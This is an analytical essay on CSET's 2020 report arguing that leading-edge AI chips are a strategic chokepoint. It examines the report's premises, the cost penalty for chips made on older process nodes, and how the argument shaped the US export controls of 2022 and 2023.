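# The CSET argument that leading-edge AI chips are a strategic chokepoint

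## What the 2020 report argues

*AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* is a report by Saif M. Khan and Alexander Mann. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, published it in April 2020 and has since replaced it with an updated version. Khan and Mann argue that the most advanced AI is too expensive to build or run without the newest specialised chips. The United States and a few allied democracies control the production of those chips, which Khan and Mann think gives these countries an opening for export controls, which are rules that forbid sending listed goods or technology abroad or require a government licence to do so.

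CSET was little more than a year old at the time. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, had backed its launch in January 2019 with $55 million over five years, under a programme on the risks of advanced AI. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had earlier run IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency. Khan had two physics degrees and had worked for a decade as an intellectual property lawyer, according to CSET's profile. IFP, another think tank, lists Khan's later posts at the White House and the Commerce Department.

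Khan and Mann's question came from Congress. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 instructed the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" and control their export. That November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, asked the public in the Federal Register (2018) how it should identify emerging technologies essential to national security. Its candidates included artificial intelligence, advanced computing and microprocessors, according to the law firm Orrick's note to clients, *Initiative to Designate Emerging and Foundational Technologies* (2018). Customs officers cannot stop artificial intelligence as such at a border, because it travels as program code, data, published research and chips. Someone had to work out which of these forms an export control could restrict.

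In the same month, Khan (2020) condensed the case into a two-page brief, *Why AI Chips Matter*, without Mann as co-author. The brief is blunter than the report in places, so it matters which one a claim comes from.

### Transistors and the slowing of Moore's law

A chip calculates with transistors, tiny switches whose on and off states stand for 1 and 0. Smaller transistors run faster and use less energy, and more of them fit on a chip. Manufacturers shrink them in generations called process nodes, named in nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre). These names are now more labels for a generation than measurements of any part of the transistor. *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020) dates mass production at the 90 nm node to 2003, at 16 nm to 2014 and at 5 nm to 2020. Leading-edge chips are those from the newest nodes. Khan's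 brief defines "state-of-the-art" as 16 nm and below, which in 2020 covered the four most advanced generations.

From the 1960s until the 2010s, the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years, a pattern called Moore's law. Chips became millions of times faster and more efficient. By 2020 each doubling was taking longer, because transistors had shrunk to a few atoms across and each further step required more capital and more people with scarce skills. Khan and Flynn report that a factory for the newest chips cost over $10 billion.

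This slowdown is central to the argument. Rising costs pushed manufacturers out of leading-edge production, leaving it to a few companies, and changed which chips were worth designing. A general-purpose chip, such as the central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer, runs any program reasonably well and sells in enormous numbers. While CPUs improved quickly, a specialised chip had little time to earn back its design costs before the next CPU caught up with it. Specialised chips became worth designing once that improvement slowed and demand for AI grew. Khan and Mann equate a thousandfold gain in efficiency with 26 years of CPU progress under Moore's law, which implies about ten doublings at 2.6 years each.

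### Why neural networks suit special chips

By AI, Khan and Mann mean systems that need heavy computation, above all deep neural networks. A network of this kind passes numbers through layers. In each layer it multiplies the incoming numbers x by stored numbers w, the weights, and adds up the products, so that output number i is

y_i = w_i1·x_1 + w_i2·x_2 + … + w_in·x_n.

Training means adjusting a neural network's weights on data until the outputs are good. Inference means running the finished network on new inputs. Both consist mostly of vast numbers of weighted sums, and the outputs within a layer can all be computed at the same time.

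Khan and Mann count three kinds of hardware as AI chips. Developers did most training in 2020 on graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed for drawing images. They used field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits a buyer can reconfigure after manufacture, mostly for inference. Application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs) are custom chips for one class of calculation, and designers can build them for training or inference. FPGAs have since become less prominent. *What you need to know about AI chips*, a November 2026 overview from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing trends, gives Nvidia's GPUs and the custom chips of Google and Amazon as its examples of prominent AI chips.

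Khan and Mann identify four design features that set all three apart from a CPU. The most basic is parallel calculation. A CPU works through instructions largely in sequence, while an AI chip has many small arithmetic units that compute a layer's outputs at the same time.

Using low-precision numbers makes those units smaller. A neural network tolerates rounding, so a chip can store each number with 16 or 8 binary digits instead of 32. The number of transistors in a multiplying circuit grows very roughly with the square of the number of digits, so halving the digits lets about four multipliers fit in the space of one.

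The third feature is faster memory access. Fetching a number from separate memory takes much longer than multiplying it, and the arithmetic units sit idle if the numbers do not arrive in time. Khan and Mann give the example of a chip that stores an entire AI algorithm on itself. That example is now dated. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how developers now train and deploy models on thousands of chips at once. Those chips still have to get data to their arithmetic units in time.

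The last feature is software. Specialised programming languages let a developer describe operations on whole grids of numbers, and those descriptions translate efficiently into instructions for the chip's parallel circuits. Together, the four features make an AI chip slow and inefficient at most other work.

### The four premises

Khan and Mann do not number their steps, but the reasoning breaks down into four premises:

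1. The cost and speed of computation limit cutting-edge AI.
2. Only leading-edge specialised chips supply that computation at a tolerable cost.
3. The United States and its allies control the production of these chips, and China cannot soon replace it.
4. Software, data and algorithms are poor targets for export controls, while hardware is a good one.

The conclusion that chips offer an opening for export controls depends on all four premises. Without premise 2, a country that lost access to the newest chips could make do with older ones, and the allies' control of production would hardly matter. Premise 2 is also a claim about cost. Khan and Mann estimate that using older or general-purpose chips costs tens to thousands of times as much, and infer that staying at the frontier with such chips is "virtually impossible". Older chips can still do the same computations, so the inference depends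 on how large the extra cost is and how much a government would pay.

### What computation cost in 2020

In support of premise 1, Khan and Mann write that training a leading AI algorithm can take a month of computing time and cost $100 million, but later in the same summary they put the cost at "tens of millions" of dollars. Khan's brief gives a range of $5 million to $100 million for the leading algorithms of Google's DeepMind, including AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go. Khan took that range from an article on the website Towards Data Science about a program by another company, OpenAI, so it is weak evidence of what DeepMind spent.

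OpenAI's 2017 tax filing is stronger evidence. Khan notes that computation made up nearly 30 percent of its costs that year, which is a large share for a single input, though some 70 percent went to other things. The growth in computation supports the premise better. Khan cites an OpenAI analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, who found that the computation used in cutting-edge training had doubled every few months since 2012. If costs grow at a similar rate for long, computation comes to dominate the budget, whatever its initial share.

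The 2020 report was right about the direction of things on this point. Epoch AI in late 2026 describes access to AI chips as one of the biggest factors shaping AI progress, with demand still exceeding supply. But developers need a large number of chips as well as the newest ones. IAPS cites an estimate that about 40 percent of the growth in training computation came from using more chips, 33 percent from longer training runs and only 27 percent from better chips.

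### Who made the chips

*Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019) points out that in 2019 no country, including the United States, could make leading AI chips alone. Premise 3 is therefore about a group of countries whose firms held different stages of one supply chain.

American firms dominated chip design and the software used for it. According to Khan and Mann, Chinese designers were far behind and depended on the American software. These designers also had their chips made abroad, because non-Chinese foundries (companies that make chips to other firms' designs) had more capacity and better quality.

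Manufacturing had thinned out node by node. Khan and Flynn counted the chipmakers that in 2019 had, or planned, capacity at a given node or below:

| Headquarters | 180 nm (1999) | 90 nm (2003) | 45 nm (2007) | 16 nm (2014) | 5 nm (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24 | 11 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Taiwan | 9 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| South Korea | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| China | 19 | 16 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
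| Japan | 18 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 20 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 94 | 48 | 26 | 12 | 3 |

The years are when each node reached mass production. Of the last three firms, Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung were making 5 nm chips, and Intel still hoped to.

Khan's brief puts the factories able to make state-of-the-art AI chips at 8.5 percent of world chip capacity. By Khan and Flynn's figures, Chinese firms held 15.2 percent of all chip capacity but only 2.6 percent of capacity at 16 nm and below. All of that 2.6 percent belonged to SMIC, China's top chipmaker, whose 14 nm lines were partly "aspirational". Multiplying 8.5 percent by 2.6 percent gives China's advanced factories perhaps 0.2 percent of the world's total chip capacity.

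According to the brief, American, Taiwanese and South Korean firms control "essentially all" of the relevant factories, whereas Khan and Mann write of a "large majority". Khan and Flynn's figures support the more modest wording. The three countries' firms had 95.3 percent of capacity at 16 nm and below when newer nodes were given more weight, and about 88 percent without that weighting.

The tightest concentration was further upstream, in the machines that foundries use. American firms had 47 percent of the market for manufacturing equipment, Japanese firms 30 percent and Dutch firms 17 percent, according to *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn 2020). China produced about 2 percent. The hardest machines to replace are those for photolithography, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML made the most advanced type,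 extreme ultraviolet machines, which cost more than $100 million each. ASML and Nikon of Japan were the only suppliers of the previous type, which served nodes from 45 nm down to 7 nm.

### "At least a decade"

Khan and Mann warn that these advantages "could disappear", given China's efforts to build an advanced chip industry, but their summary doesn't say when. In the brief, Khan writes that if the United States and its allies acted together to restrict China's access to chip technology, China might have no state-of-the-art production of its own "for at least a decade, if not longer".

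Khan refers readers to the 2019 paper for the policy ideas behind this sentence, and that paper contains an earlier form of the estimate. In it, Khan judged it very likely that China would fail to build a competitive photolithography industry within ten years. The main obstacle was know-how that engineers acquire only by doing the work, and Khan conceded that it was unclear how long a determined China would need to acquire it. Khan called the analysis "preliminary" and said that a thorough assessment would take further research. The ten-year estimate is therefore an informed judgement made after consulting experts, and neither paper includes a model of China's progress to support it.

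China's record gave some grounds for that judgement. According to Khan and Flynn, by 2017 one of its state chip funds had put $8.3 billion into factories and only about $1 billion into equipment and materials. This evidence is limited because China made those choices while it could still buy foreign machines. It would have good reason to spend differently if it could no longer import them.

The estimate makes more sense as a forecast of decline than it does read literally. The brief defines state-of-the-art as beginning at 16 nm, and SMIC had already introduced a little capacity at 14 nm, so the literal forecast had failed before Khan published it. In the 2019 paper, Khan expected Chinese foundries without foreign equipment to fall back eventually to 90 nm at best. Khan and Flynn explain that the imported machines would gradually reach the end of their lives and China would have nothing to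 replace them with.

### Targets, and the word "chokepoint"

Khan and Mann state premise 4 in a single clause of their summary and don't defend it there. The defence is in Flynn's paper, published two months earlier. Flynn argues that companies publish general-purpose AI software for free and want it to spread, so nobody has a motive to police copying. The basic algorithms are published research, often decades old. Flynn thought some narrower items were worth controlling, such as trained systems for surveillance or data of military value, but found that existing rules already covered them. By contrast, manufacturing machines are large and few, a handful of firms make them, and officials can define and track them relatively easily.

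Flynn's reasoning favours export controls on chipmaking equipment and does not carry over directly to chips. Flynn called AI chips "not yet a promising target" because a country that was cut off from chips but could still buy the equipment would learn to make its own. Khan and Mann leave the question of the best targets within the supply chain to other CSET papers, and claim only that the concentration of supply "provides an opportunity" for export controls.

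The report's summary uses the phrase "points of control" rather than "chokepoint", and in the brief Khan prefers "strategic assets". A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain held by so few suppliers that they can deny it to others. Khan's 2019 paper names photolithography equipment as the primary "choke-point" in China's AI chip supply chain, and other kinds of equipment as secondary ones. Khan and Flynn also apply the term to equipment, and CSET's later report *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* extends it to advanced materials, design software and licences for chip designs. These are all things China needs in order to make chips, so calling the AI chip itself a chokepoint extends the term to something a country needs in order to make AI. A note in Khan's 2019 paper comes close to doing this, presenting AI chips as a model case of strategic dependency, where a state that relies on a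 few foreign suppliers risks being cut off.

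## How much more older chips cost

Premise 2, that only leading-edge specialised chips make advanced AI affordable, contains two comparisons: AI chips with CPUs, which is about design, and chips made on new process nodes with similar chips made on old ones, which is about manufacturing. The distinction matters for export controls because a country without access to new nodes can still design AI chips and make them on old ones.

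In the brief, Khan estimates that a chip from a state-of-the-art node is at least 10 times as cost-effective over a three-year life as a similar chip made with old technology, and that an AI chip is 10 to 1,000 times as cost-effective as a CPU for training. He multiplies these estimates to conclude that a state-of-the-art AI chip is 100 to 10,000 times as cost-effective for training as a CPU from an old node. But a country that could make AI chips on the old node would have no reason to train on CPUs. In the longer report, Khan and Mann keep the two comparisons separate and give the penalty for using older AI chips as "at least an order of magnitude".

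The CPU half of the argument is safer. Khan and Mann equate a thousandfold gain with 26 years of CPU progress, but that gain is the top of Khan's range. The bottom is a tenfold gain, which is worth less than nine years. Even a tenfold gain would justify the price of an AI chip today. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that Nvidia's top chip of 2025 cost almost five times as much as the best server CPUs and used two to three times as much power.

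The tenfold node penalty is more doubtful, and it is the part that matters if China has to rely on old factories.

### The price of the same chip at each node

CSET's cost model starts from a hypothetical 5 nm chip of about 600 square millimetres, the size of a large GPU. Foundries print chips on silicon discs called wafers and charge by the wafer, so the model estimates a wafer price for each node and divides it by the number of chips per wafer.

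| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of mass production | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
| Capital invested for each wafer of yearly output | $11,220 | $13,169 | $14,267 | $16,746 |
| Of which, capital consumed in 2020 | $993 | $1,494 | $2,330 | $4,235 |
| Foundry price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Foundry price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |
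| Chips per wafer (one price divided by the other) | 12 | 22 | 40 | 71 |

CSET's model keeps the number of transistors roughly constant, so the 16/12 nm version of the chip takes up about six times as much of a wafer as the 5 nm version. But a 5 nm wafer costs 4.3 times as much as a 16/12 nm wafer, which offsets most of the difference. As a result, the 16/12 nm chip costs only 39 percent more than the 5 nm chip. The 7 nm version is slightly cheaper than the 5 nm one.

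So the purchase price doesn't produce a tenfold penalty anywhere in this range. The penalty has to come from nodes older than 16 nm or from the cost of running the chips.

Scotten Jones, whose company IC Knowledge sells its own cost models, thought CSET's wafer prices were wrong. Jones explains in *Leading Edge Foundry Wafer Prices* (2020) that CSET calculated from TSMC's accounts that depreciation averaged 24.93 percent of revenue, and applied that share to every node. CSET therefore got every wafer price in the table by dividing the capital consumed by 0.2493. It calculated the capital consumed by writing off 25.29 percent of the remaining investment each year.

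Jones objects to both steps. TSMC depreciates equipment in equal annual amounts over five years and buildings over ten, and records no depreciation after that. Margins also differ between nodes, because a foundry that has fully depreciated its machines keeps part of the saving as profit. The depreciation method has a large effect on the result. Capital invested per wafer is only 1.5 times as high at 5 nm as at 16/12 nm, and the rest of the 4.3-fold difference in price comes from how much the older factories are assumed to have depreciated.

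Jones concludes that CSET's prices are too low at 90 nm and too high at 5 nm, though not by an order of magnitude. Mujtaba's *TSMC 3nm Wafer Pricing Revealed* cites prices from the trade paper DigiTimes of $10,000 for a 7 nm wafer and $16,000 for a 5 nm wafer, which suggest that CSET's errors at the newest nodes are modest.

Both errors that Jones identifies make old nodes look better than they are, so correcting them strengthens Khan and Mann's argument. How much depends on the true ratio of wafer prices. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, uses estimates in which a 5 nm wafer costs only 2.11 times as much as a 12 nm one. If that ratio is right and CSET's chip counts hold, the older chip costs about 2.8 times as much as the 5 nm one, a significant penalty but far less than tenfold.

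Later nodes cost even more. DigiTimes put a 3 nm wafer at $20,000, and Shilov's *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike* gives $30,000 for a 2 nm wafer. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI chip cost about $5.40 to make on TSMC's 5 nm node and roughly $11 on its A16 node, three generations later. Creative Strategies is more confident that the cost is rising than it is of the exact figures. If the cost is rising, speed and lower energy use have to justify the price of the newest chips, because their transistors are no longer cheaper.

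### How much of the penalty is electricity

Khan and Mann attribute most of the extra cost to energy, writing that the electricity costs of older AI chips "quickly balloon to unaffordable levels". A circuit at 12 nm uses about 2.3 times as much power as the same circuit at 5 nm, based on the estimates in *Defying Moore*. As a rough calculation, if the 5 nm chip draws 300 watts continuously for three years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs about $790, more than three times its foundry price. Electricity for the 12 nm version costs about $1,830. Adding CSET's chip prices brings the totals to about $1,030 and $2,160, so the older chip costs about 2.1 times as much to buy and run.

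The ratio changes little with the price of electricity, from 2.0 at 5 cents to 2.2 at 20 cents. If electricity were free, it would fall to 1.4, the ratio of the purchase prices, and at any electricity price it can't exceed 2.3, the ratio of the energy use. An older chip could therefore cost ten times as much overall only if it cost at least ten times as much to buy or used at least ten times as much energy per calculation. The difference between 12 nm and 5 nm chips is too small for either.

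The three-year life is also debatable, and a longer one would make energy a larger share of the total cost. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), puts the useful life at one to three years, although companies spread the chips' cost over five or six. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it.

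Energy matters less at the prices buyers pay for chips. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022, according to Epoch AI. That price includes memory, packaging and Nvidia's profit, and is far higher than the few hundred dollars in CSET's table. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) assumes that energy makes up 10 percent of the cost of a large training cluster, with servers at 71 percent and networking at 19 percent. Using ten times as much energy would raise the total cost of such a cluster by 90 percent. Energy would be a larger share of the cost for a country that made its own chips at close to foundry prices.

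Using ten times the energy would also require ten times the power supply, which buyers can't always get quickly, however much they pay. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), xAI's Colossus, the most powerful AI supercomputer as of March 2025, needed about 300 megawatts. A machine with the same performance and a tenth of the efficiency would need about 3 gigawatts, roughly the output of three nuclear reactors.

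### What a newer node adds to performance

Counting transistors assumes that a chip can put every extra one to use. *Defying Moore* challenges this by dividing a neural network's running time into three parts. Some operations are limited by arithmetic, some by the rate at which data arrives from memory (bandwidth), and some by delays that neither more arithmetic nor more bandwidth would remove (latency). If r is each part's share of the running time and s is how much faster the new node makes that part, then

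speedup = 1 / (r_bandwidth/s_bandwidth + r_compute/s_compute + r_latency/s_latency).

Take a move from 12 nm to 3 nm with the chip's area unchanged. The article estimates that 6.7 times as much arithmetic fits in the space and runs 2.165 times as fast, so s_compute is 14.5. Memory bandwidth stays the same, because it depends on the attached memory and even a 16 nm chip can use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip. So s_bandwidth is 1. For latency, the article raises the gain in area to a power between 0.25 and 1, and a power of 0.5 gives 2.6. For a language model it takes shares of 64 percent compute, 10 percent latency and 26 percent bandwidth:

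1 / (0.26/1 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9.

The arithmetic runs 14.5 times as fast, but the whole chip speeds up less than threefold because memory still limits it. Moving from 12 nm to 5 nm makes the chip 2.6 times as fast. Since the article estimates that a 5 nm wafer costs 2.11 times as much, performance per dollar of silicon is only about 1.2 times as high, before counting energy.

The 64 percent share is a weak point. It comes from a hypothetical 3 nm successor to the H100, but the formula needs the share on the old chip, where slower arithmetic takes up more of the time. For Nvidia's older V100, the article reports measured compute shares of 72 percent for the language model BERT and 80 percent for a speech-recognition network. With those shares, the formula gives speedups of about 3.2 and 4.5, which are higher than the headline figure but still well short of ten.

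The assumption of fixed bandwidth is easier to defend. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites a comparison of two nodes in which arithmetic took 2.1 to 4.3 times as much energy on the older node, while fetching data from external memory over a conventional interface took the same energy on both. Memory improved through packaging, when chipmakers placed HBM close to the processor.

*Defying Moore* then examines whether better design could make up for an old node. It simulates a 12 nm architecture called Galileo, which drops the parts of a GPU that neural networks don't need and moves data between its tiles more efficiently. One version has about the same peak arithmetic speed as Nvidia's 7 nm A100. In simulation, it ran a standard set of AI tasks 2.5 times as fast as the A100 in inference and 2.2 times as fast in training, with six to seven times the energy efficiency. A version as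 large as chipmaking machines can print was 1.4 times as fast as the 5 nm H100 in inference and 1.1 times as fast in training.

Nobody has manufactured either version. Both designs use HBM, which a country under export controls might also struggle to get, and developers would have to write new software for them. The larger design also performed worse than the H100 at training BERT, the task in the set closest to a modern large language model. The article attributes this to the H100's use of 8-bit numbers, which the 12 nm design could adopt as well. But a rival with access to 5 nm could also build Galileo on that node, which the article estimates would make it up to 2.6 times as fast.

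*Breaking the Memory Wall for AI Chip with a New Dimension* (2020) describes one manufactured example of a cheap chip from an old node, the 40 nm Sunrise. Its silicon cost $0.43 for each trillion operations per second, against an estimated $0.66 for a competing 7 nm chip. The one-off costs of preparing it for production were also lower, at $2.2 million against $24 million. But the comparison leaves out the cost of electricity, and by the paper's figures it would take about 20 Sunrise chips to match one of the 7 nm chips.

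### What buyers have paid since 2020

Market data are a better guide than either model to what falling behind costs, although they mix improvements in design with improvements in manufacturing. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's H100 of 2022 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as its P100 of 2016. On this measure, a developer stuck with six-year-old chips would have paid well over ten times as much for the same computation. But the P100 is an unusually weak starting point because it lacks tensor cores, which are circuits built for multiplying grids of numbers. Nvidia added them only in 2017, as Del Sozzo and colleagues note, and any chip designer can use them on an old node too.

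Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of chips companies have bought since 2023 grew by 49 percent a year. At that rate, chips would need to be 5.8 years behind the leading edge to cost ten times as much for the same performance. The 90 percent confidence interval for the growth rate gives a range of 4.5 to 7.5 years. Under Epoch AI's longer-run trend, in which performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, the lag would be more than eight years.

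Performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Being two years behind can therefore cost very little or quite a lot. At the end of 2025, a Blackwell GB300 gave 3.6 times the performance per dollar of an A100 bought two years earlier.

These figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, and they depend on whose profit the price includes. Google's TPU v6e offers 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the GB300, partly because Epoch AI prices the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's margin. A state that made its own chips could also avoid Nvidia's margin, which would offset some of the extra cost of using an older node.

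Scarcity also keeps the value of older chips high. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), a Washington think tank, reports that renting an H100 costs more now than it did several years ago because demand has grown faster than efficiency. Developers would not pay that much if using the previous generation made their work unaffordable.

### Whole clusters, and who can afford them

Comparing individual chips understates the extra cost of older ones in one respect, because a cluster of slower chips needs more servers and networking. While the US government was deciding whether to let Nvidia sell the H200, a Hopper-generation chip, to China, IFP estimated that a training cluster of H200s costs about 50 percent more than an equally powerful one of B300s, the flagship Blackwell chip. TSMC makes both generations on a 4 nm process, so the difference comes from chip design and isn't evidence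 about the cost of older nodes.

The table extends IFP's assumptions to older chips, comparing each with the B300. It uses IFP's server rents and power figures, and its shares of 71, 19 and 10 percent for servers, networking and energy. Networking costs are assumed to rise in proportion to the number of servers.

| Chip | Servers needed to match one B300 server | Server cost | Energy use | Cluster cost |
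|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 2.25 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| A100 | 7.2 | 1.9 times | 3.1 times | 3.0 times |
| V100 | 36 | 3.3 times | 8.3 times | 10 times |

Only the V100, a 2017 design eight years older than the B300, has a tenfold cost penalty. Networking accounts for about two-thirds of that penalty, and energy for less than a tenth. The comparison also puts the V100 at a disadvantage because it calculates with 16-bit numbers while the B300 uses 8-bit ones. IFP notes that developers still trained most models with 16-bit numbers in 2025, and for those models the penalty would be roughly half as large.

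The gap could widen again if developers learn to train with 4-bit numbers, which Blackwell chips support and Hopper chips do not. IFP estimates that an H200 cluster would then deliver a fifth of a B300 cluster's performance per dollar. For inference, the H200 is already up to five times as expensive on large models that must respond quickly, but its cost is close to equal on many other tasks. Nvidia advertises a 30-fold advantage for Blackwell. IFP reduces that to 1.7 by adjusting for number formats, networking and price, which is a good reason to be wary of figures reached by multiplication, like the brief's 10,000.

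Khan and Mann's estimate of an order of magnitude is therefore about right for chips six to eight years behind, but too high for chips one or two generations old. Whether even a tenfold increase in cost makes frontier AI "virtually impossible" depends on the total cost. Khan estimates that training a leading system costs up to $100 million. Ten times that is $1 billion, which a determined government could have paid in 2020.

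AI supercomputers have become much more expensive since the CSET argument was published. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts the hardware cost of Colossus at $7 billion and projects $200 billion for the leading machine of June 2030 if growth continues. A threefold penalty for using older chips would raise that to $600 billion, and a tenfold penalty would raise it to $2 trillion. Premise 2 was overstated when Khan and Mann wrote it, but the same penalty is much harder to pay at today's scale.

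## How the argument entered export controls and compute governance

In October 2022 the US government cut China off from the best AI chips and the machines for making them. By then several people who had argued at CSET for controls on chip technology were working in the White House. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that Khan, Jason Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra had joined the Biden administration by 2021. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy.

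### What CSET can take credit for

Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, told The Wire China that CSET and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) were the two outside institutions that had influenced the policy most. The NSCAI, which Congress had set up, recommended export controls on China in 2021. The two institutions overlapped, since Matheny was also an NSCAI commissioner.

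All this is good evidence that CSET's people shaped the policy, but much weaker evidence that *AI Chips* did. The Wire China credits CSET's reports as a group. The background section of the October 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), cites earlier government notices and the intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, but no think tank.

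The order of events suggests that the controls drew on other CSET papers. During the presidential transition, the future officials already had instructions to start work on controls for manufacturing equipment, and they added AI chips as an extension of that plan. Flynn had recommended controls on equipment, both alone and in a paper with Khan. Khan and Mann contributed an explanation of why someone worried about AI should care about chip factories.

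Reasoning that matches the CSET argument is easy to find. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra describes a "significant advantage" in chipmaking that the United States shares with Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan, and asks how long it can last. This is premise 3, that the allies control production and China cannot soon replace it. But anyone who studied the supply chain could have reached the same view, so the similarity doesn't prove that Chhabra got it from Khan and Mann.

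The US government had also been learning from experience before CSET opened in 2019. In April 2018 BIS barred American companies from supplying the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE, which stopped its main operations within weeks. Reuters reported in January 2020 that American officials had begun pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to keep ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China.

Officials learned how far export law could reach from the case of Huawei, China's largest telecoms equipment maker. In 2019 the first Trump administration put Huawei on the Entity List, a blacklist of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. Allen recalls that suppliers kept selling to Huawei by arguing that goods not shipped from the United States were not American exports. The administration responded in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made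 abroad with American technology. It could then stop TSMC from making chips for Huawei. Chris McGuire, who led research at NSCAI and later joined the Biden administration, told The Wire China that analysts saw that the United States held "a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain", and that President Trump's officials had shown that the government had the legal means to exploit it.

President Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, and officials wanted them in force before Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's H100. China's military exercises around Taiwan that August added urgency, according to a former official. The United States would probably have tightened restrictions on chip exports to China somewhat even without CSET. People from CSET and NSCAI plausibly had more influence on the controls' scope and their focus on AI.

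### The rule of October 2022

BIS justified the rule by China's military modernisation, including nuclear weapons design, and by its surveillance of its own citizens. It needed a definition that separated AI chips from ordinary ones, and it chose two measurements. A chip required a licence for China if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and also scored at least 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic:

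score = trillions of operations per second × number of binary digits in each operation.

Multiplying operations per second by bit length keeps a chip's score from changing merely because it switches number formats. Nvidia's A100 does 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 312 trillion on 16-bit numbers, and scores 4,992 either way. It transfers data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. BIS had therefore set both thresholds just low enough to cover the A100, which Nvidia released in 2020.

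The rule applied the foreign direct product principle to these chips wherever a foundry made them, which mattered because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. BIS adopted a "presumption of denial" for most licence applications, meaning it would refuse a licence unless the applicant gave it a strong reason not to.

The other half of the rule concerned factories. BIS put some advanced manufacturing equipment on its control list. It also required a licence for any item under its jurisdiction, however ordinary, if the exporter knew it was going to a Chinese factory making advanced chips. American citizens and residents, including engineers who install and repair the machines, needed a licence to help such a factory. Khan had argued in 2019 that China's main obstacle in photolithography was a lack of hands-on know-how.

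BIS defined an advanced factory for logic chips, which perform calculations, as one that works at 16 or 14 nm or below, or uses non-planar transistors, whose channels stand up from the silicon surface. For memory chips, it set separate thresholds of 18 nm or below for DRAM (working memory) and 128 layers or more for flash storage.

The first of these limits matches the line in Khan's brief, which defined "state-of-the-art" as 16 nm and below. The change in transistor design is a simpler explanation for the match than borrowing from the brief. TSMC moved to non-planar transistors at 16 nm, and Samsung and SMIC did so at 14 nm, so an engineer looking for a natural break in the sequence of nodes would probably choose the same place. BIS had used a stricter definition of "advanced" when it put SMIC on the Entity List in December 2020, presuming denial only for items uniquely needed at 10 nm and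 below. The 2022 line covered production that SMIC already had, so its purpose was partly to push China back, as well as to stop it from advancing.

The United States acted before its allies had agreed to follow. Alan Estevez, the official in charge of BIS, called this a "down payment" to show that the United States would bear costs itself. By the end of January 2023 Japan and the Netherlands had agreed to adopt controls too, although theirs remained narrower, and the three governments disagreed about whether their engineers could service machines in China. Premise 3 treats the allies as a group, but they acted together only after months of pressure.

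### Why BIS rewrote the thresholds in 2023

Nvidia responded by slowing the links between chips. Its A800 and H800, made for the Chinese market, exchanged data at rates below the limit of 600 gigabytes per second (Fortune, 2023) but kept the computing speed of the A100 and H100. The rule restricted only chips that exceeded both limits, so Nvidia could export the new chips to China.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the data exchange test. A chip now fell under the controls if its score, renamed total processing performance (TPP), was at least 4,800. The table applies the old and new rules to chips, using Nvidia's published speeds.

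| Chip | TPP | Data exchange (GB per second) | Licence for China under 2022 rule | Licence for China under 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No | No |

Buyers could get around a limit on each chip's TPP by connecting many smaller chips, so BIS added a test of performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92, just below the A100's density of about 6. BIS also controlled a lower band of chips, those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

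Performance density is the part of the chip rules closest to premise 2, because a designer can raise it by specialising the chip or by moving to a newer node. But it measures technical quality, and BIS did not have to show that lower-density chips would make AI unaffordable.

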